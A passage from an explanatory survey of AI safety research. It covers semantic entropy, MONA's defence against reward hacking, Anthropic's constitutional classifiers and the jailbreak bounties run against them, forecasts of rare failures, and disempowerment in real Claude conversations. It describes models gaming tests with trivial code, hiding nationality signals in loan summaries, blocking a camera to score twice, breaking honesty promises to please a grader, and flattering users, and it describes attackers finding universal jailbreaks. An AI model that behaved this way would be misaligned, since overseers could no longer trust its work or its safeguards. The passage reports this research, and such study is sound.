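Farquhar, who trained outside AIMS but in the same group as Smith, applied the group's work on uncertainty to language models more directly than Smith or Sharma did. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published in *Nature* a way to detect some of the false answers these models give. The paper came from Oxford, with Gal as senior author, although Farquhar had already joined DeepMind.

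The difficulty with measuring a language model's uncertainty is that it can word one answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, and a simple count treats them as disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that two answers belong together if each implies the other.
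3. Compute the entropy over the groups, taking each group's share of the answers as its probability.

Suppose someone asks a model for the year of an obscure treaty ten times. Five answers give one year, three give another and two give a third. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats. This is close to the maximum for three groups, 1.10, which is a good reason to distrust the answer. If all ten give the same year, the entropy is zero, even if the model words the answers differently.

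The method works without access to the model's weights or labelled examples of false answers, but it requires several answers to every question, which multiplies the computation needed. In a University of Oxford statement, Gal called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

Semantic entropy misses consistent errors. If the model learned the wrong year from its training data, all ten answers may give that year, and the entropy is again zero. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), adding that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic". Smith's detector for adversarial examples had the same weakness, because it also depended on disagreement between samples. Semantic entropy can also be high when the model knows all the relevant facts, because an ambiguous question can produce several groups of answers. Mutual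 information was meant to avoid this problem.

### MONA and reward hacking

Farquhar's main experiment at Google DeepMind, again part of the comparison case, is about reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way the designers did not want. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives each action credit for rewards that arrive later:

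value of an action = r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This credit lets a model learn long plans, including plans to undermine its own evaluation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

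value of an action = r(now) + approval(now)

The overseer approves an action if it seems likely to be useful later, without waiting to see what happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the main experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. The reward depended on how many of the ten tests the code passed.

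In one problem, the model had to write a program that recognises isosceles triangles, those with at least two equal sides. It could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then a useless program that passes them by always answering "true". The model learned this kind of trick under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the test-writing step got credit for the code's later success.

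The setup was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned. The results were consistent across ten runs of each method.

A second experiment shows MONA's loss in performance more clearly. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while an applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced summaries that signalled nationality through their tone, so an English applicant got a more doubtful summary than a Welsh one with identical finances. With MONA, decisions did not depend on nationality, and the score stayed at about the best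 possible without that information.

That loss was desirable, but MONA also gives up brilliant plans if people can't see their point. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they considered easy enough to detect and correct.

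The hidden signals came back when the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model actually decided each loan, so the source of the approval matters a great deal. MONA also does not address one-step reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues' main example is sycophancy, for which they cite Sharma's work, since a flattering answer earns its reward immediately.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) measures how hard it is to supply good approval. In its simple grid game, taken from the original MONA paper, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera then ends the game, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5% of the time, while those trained using MONA with perfect approval never did. When a trained model gave the approval, the best version didn't cheat either, but it did the intended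 task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small trial runs, so better training might narrow the gap.

Newer evidence suggests the problem MONA addresses is becoming more pressing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied models that work out what their grader rewards and do it, even against their developers' wishes. They trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. One version described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest.

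A copy from late in o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures were 40% and 24% for a copy from earlier in the same run. A model like the later copy could pass any safety test if it correctly predicts what the grader rewards. The run had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks.

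Højmark and colleagues did not test MONA, which would be at best a partial remedy. It removes the incentive to set up rewards several steps ahead, but each action still gets a higher reward if it impresses the overseer.

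## Stress tests and studies of deployed models

Between early 2025 and January 2026, Sharma worked at Anthropic on three problems that arise when a model has millions of users: some people try to break it, some requests are so rare that no test includes them, and some users rely on it for personal decisions.

### Classifiers that guard a model

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks often get past that training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added separate models, called classifiers, that check a conversation and stop it if it would give real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma was one of seven joint first authors and supervised the later stages of the project.

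The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need detailed help with most of them and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The defence works as follows:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed and what isn't. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not.
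2. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests and answers for every category. Automatic translation, paraphrasing and disguise add variety, and contractors supply more harmless requests.
3. Two classifiers learn from these examples. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as it appears, estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

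When a new danger emerges, developers can change the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

Anthropic tested two versions, one with the best safety results and the other more practical to deploy. An estimated 183 active testers spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking the safer one, a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained such a method, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

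The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and rules about chemical weapons only. It blocked over 95% of machine-generated attacks, while the model's own training alone blocked 14%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The system needed 23.7% more computation.

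Hired testers had not attacked this version, so the public trial that followed was important. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days. Over the next two, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The trial was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the trial.

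Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the earlier test had set universal jailbreaks as its goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Nine reports had produced substantial answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues roughly estimated the value of partial success by assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a process. The chance of getting all the details for ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who already knows half the steps needs far fewer answers, so Willison's objection is strongest for attackers with some expertise.

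### Cutting the cost

In the first design, each classifier received only one side of the conversation, which further testing showed was a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request. Sharma helped supervise the project and wrote most of the paper.

The new classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the team put a cheap check in front of it that screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. This first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

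In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, the same simple tool that did better than sparse autoencoders in Smith's test. The guarded model has to compute its internal activity anyway, so the probe only adds a weighted sum. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The system averages the probe's score over recent tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it. If the average is high, a larger classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two:

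final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system increases compute use by roughly 1%.

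The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
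| One classifier for both sides | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly saves a lot of compute, but the gain in safety is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could explain some of the difference. The designs also guarded different models. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but a rebuilt version of the old design had already reached 0.073%.

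Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They had also found none against the two-stage design without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who is testing and what tools they have.

This work continues the Oxford interest in robustness. The 2018 theorem set out conditions under which adversarial examples could not exist, while the classifier papers assume that some attacks will succeed and measure how much effort people need to find one.

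### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Even a large test can miss a rare failure. If a model fails with probability p on each independent query, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A one-in-a-million failure has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 queries, and over a 99.99% chance in ten million. A developer who runs 10,000 tests will probably see nothing wrong, and the public will almost certainly run into the failure later. A test that finds no failures also doesn't prove that the rate is as low as one in a million. If the rate were three in 10,000, the same test would still find no failures about 5% of the time, and ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

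In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a single response because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a query that gets a refusal 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. The researchers estimated the probability by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful answer.

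Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method uses only the top ten in a test. It first converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

It then fits a straight line through the ten scores:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here n is the number of queries among which about one would score ψ or higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, n is 1,000 for the worst query and 100 for the tenth worst. The constants a and b come from the fit, and a is negative. Rearranging gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, for any larger n:

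ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the tenth-worst query in a test of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst has 0.001. Their values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, a ratio of 0.75. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 queries is two more tenfold increases, and multiplying 6.91 by 0.75 twice gives 3.89. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 0.02, which means it would get a harmful answer about once in 50 tries, compared with once in 1,000 for the worst query in the test.

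The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues argue that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, should fit here.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by much more. That share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates, the more dangerous mistake, made up 34% of the new forecasts and 72% of the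 simpler ones.

The advantage was smaller in a test of whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. When no instruction in the test sample made such a choice more than 50% likely, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

A developer can use these results as a warning that a test that finds no failures may be misleading, but they are too rough to certify that a model is safe. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, while a popular model receives billions. They also assumed that future queries would resemble those in the test, an assumption that attackers try to break. A forecast based on the bounty testers' attempts would not have accounted for the automated tools that experts later used against the classifiers.

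This paper relies more on probability theory than Sharma's other papers on deployed models, but its method isn't Bayesian. The researchers fit the line by ordinary least squares and give forecasts without a range of uncertainty, though they list adding one as a future improvement. Sharma was the last author and one of two contacts for the paper. Another author, William Fithian, is a statistician at Berkeley, so the method may not have come from Sharma.

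### Disempowerment in real conversations

Hired testers can show what determined people can extract from a model, but not how often ordinary users encounter problems. Researchers can estimate that frequency by extrapolation if they know which behaviour to look for and can collect typical queries. Records of real use can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but only if signs of them appear in the conversation.

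Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma led the study, carried out all the analysis and wrote most of the paper, which appeared shortly before he left Anthropic. In the paper's terms, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each problem:

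- Reality distortion: the AI could leave someone with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion about a government plot. The severe form appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral questions over to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person. The severe rate was lower than for reality distortion but above one in 10,000.
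- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, perhaps by sending a partner messages exactly as the AI wrote them. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the severe rate as one in 6,000.

Milder cases were more common. The study's closer analysis covered conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion: 7,200 for distortion of reality (about 0.5% of the sample), 7,883 for distortion of value judgements (about 0.5%) and 13,172 for distortion of actions (about 0.9%). Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

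To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models read the conversations and people see only summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 gave each remaining conversation a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe on every scale and described what had happened. The tool then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group.

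Sycophancy was the most common way that conversations distorted users' view of reality. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the AI agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs that they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and immediately regretting it.

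Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the makeup of that group may have changed over the year. The rise was gradual and roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute it to any model.

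Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that many did not notice the problem. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their values, but this was to be expected because the researchers used regret as one of the signs of such cases.

Anthropic would have a problem if it trained models on such ratings directly. In a separate test with 360 invented conversations, the researchers used a standard preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers by much. The result is milder than the ratings suggest, but it also means that ordinary preference training may not fix the problem. The study uses counts and standard confidence intervals, not the kind of Bayesian regression in Sharma's sycophancy paper, so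 the two studies mainly share a subject.

### How far to trust the labels

To check the automatic ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Because there was only one human judge, the check doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed. Being within one level is also a generous standard, because a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement and the main findings concern the severe category.

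Rare errors are a bigger concern because small checks can miss them, just as small tests miss rare failures. A severe rate of 0.076% comes to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first filter. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in 200 of the conversations that passed as severe, nearly half the severe ratings would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule that out. The first filter also wrongly removed about 12% of moderate and severe cases in a separate check. The raters and the assistants were all versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots about what counts as excessive agreement. The broad pattern across topics is probably more reliable than any exact rate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

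The study also couldn't follow users after a conversation ended. A user may ignore bad advice, or act on it and never report the result. *Who's in Charge?* therefore treats its figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound, though some of the apparent harm might have happened without the AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that an AI's influence can grow as a user stops questioning its advice, so checks on single answers may miss it.

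Experiments can fill part of the gap. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes two controlled studies of how well people solved problems after losing access to AI help. People who had stayed mentally involved while using the AI did better afterwards, although the design can't show that involvement was the cause. However, such studies measure skill, and a person can lose a skill without being disempowered in Sharma's sense. For example, someone with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still act on their own values.

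Interviews and studies that follow the same people for months would be a more direct test. In spring 2026, Anthropic also let three outside institutions use the same privacy tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to design and run their own studies of Claude usage. But they see only group descriptions and counts, according to Anthropic's report on the pilot, so they can't check the labels against the conversations.
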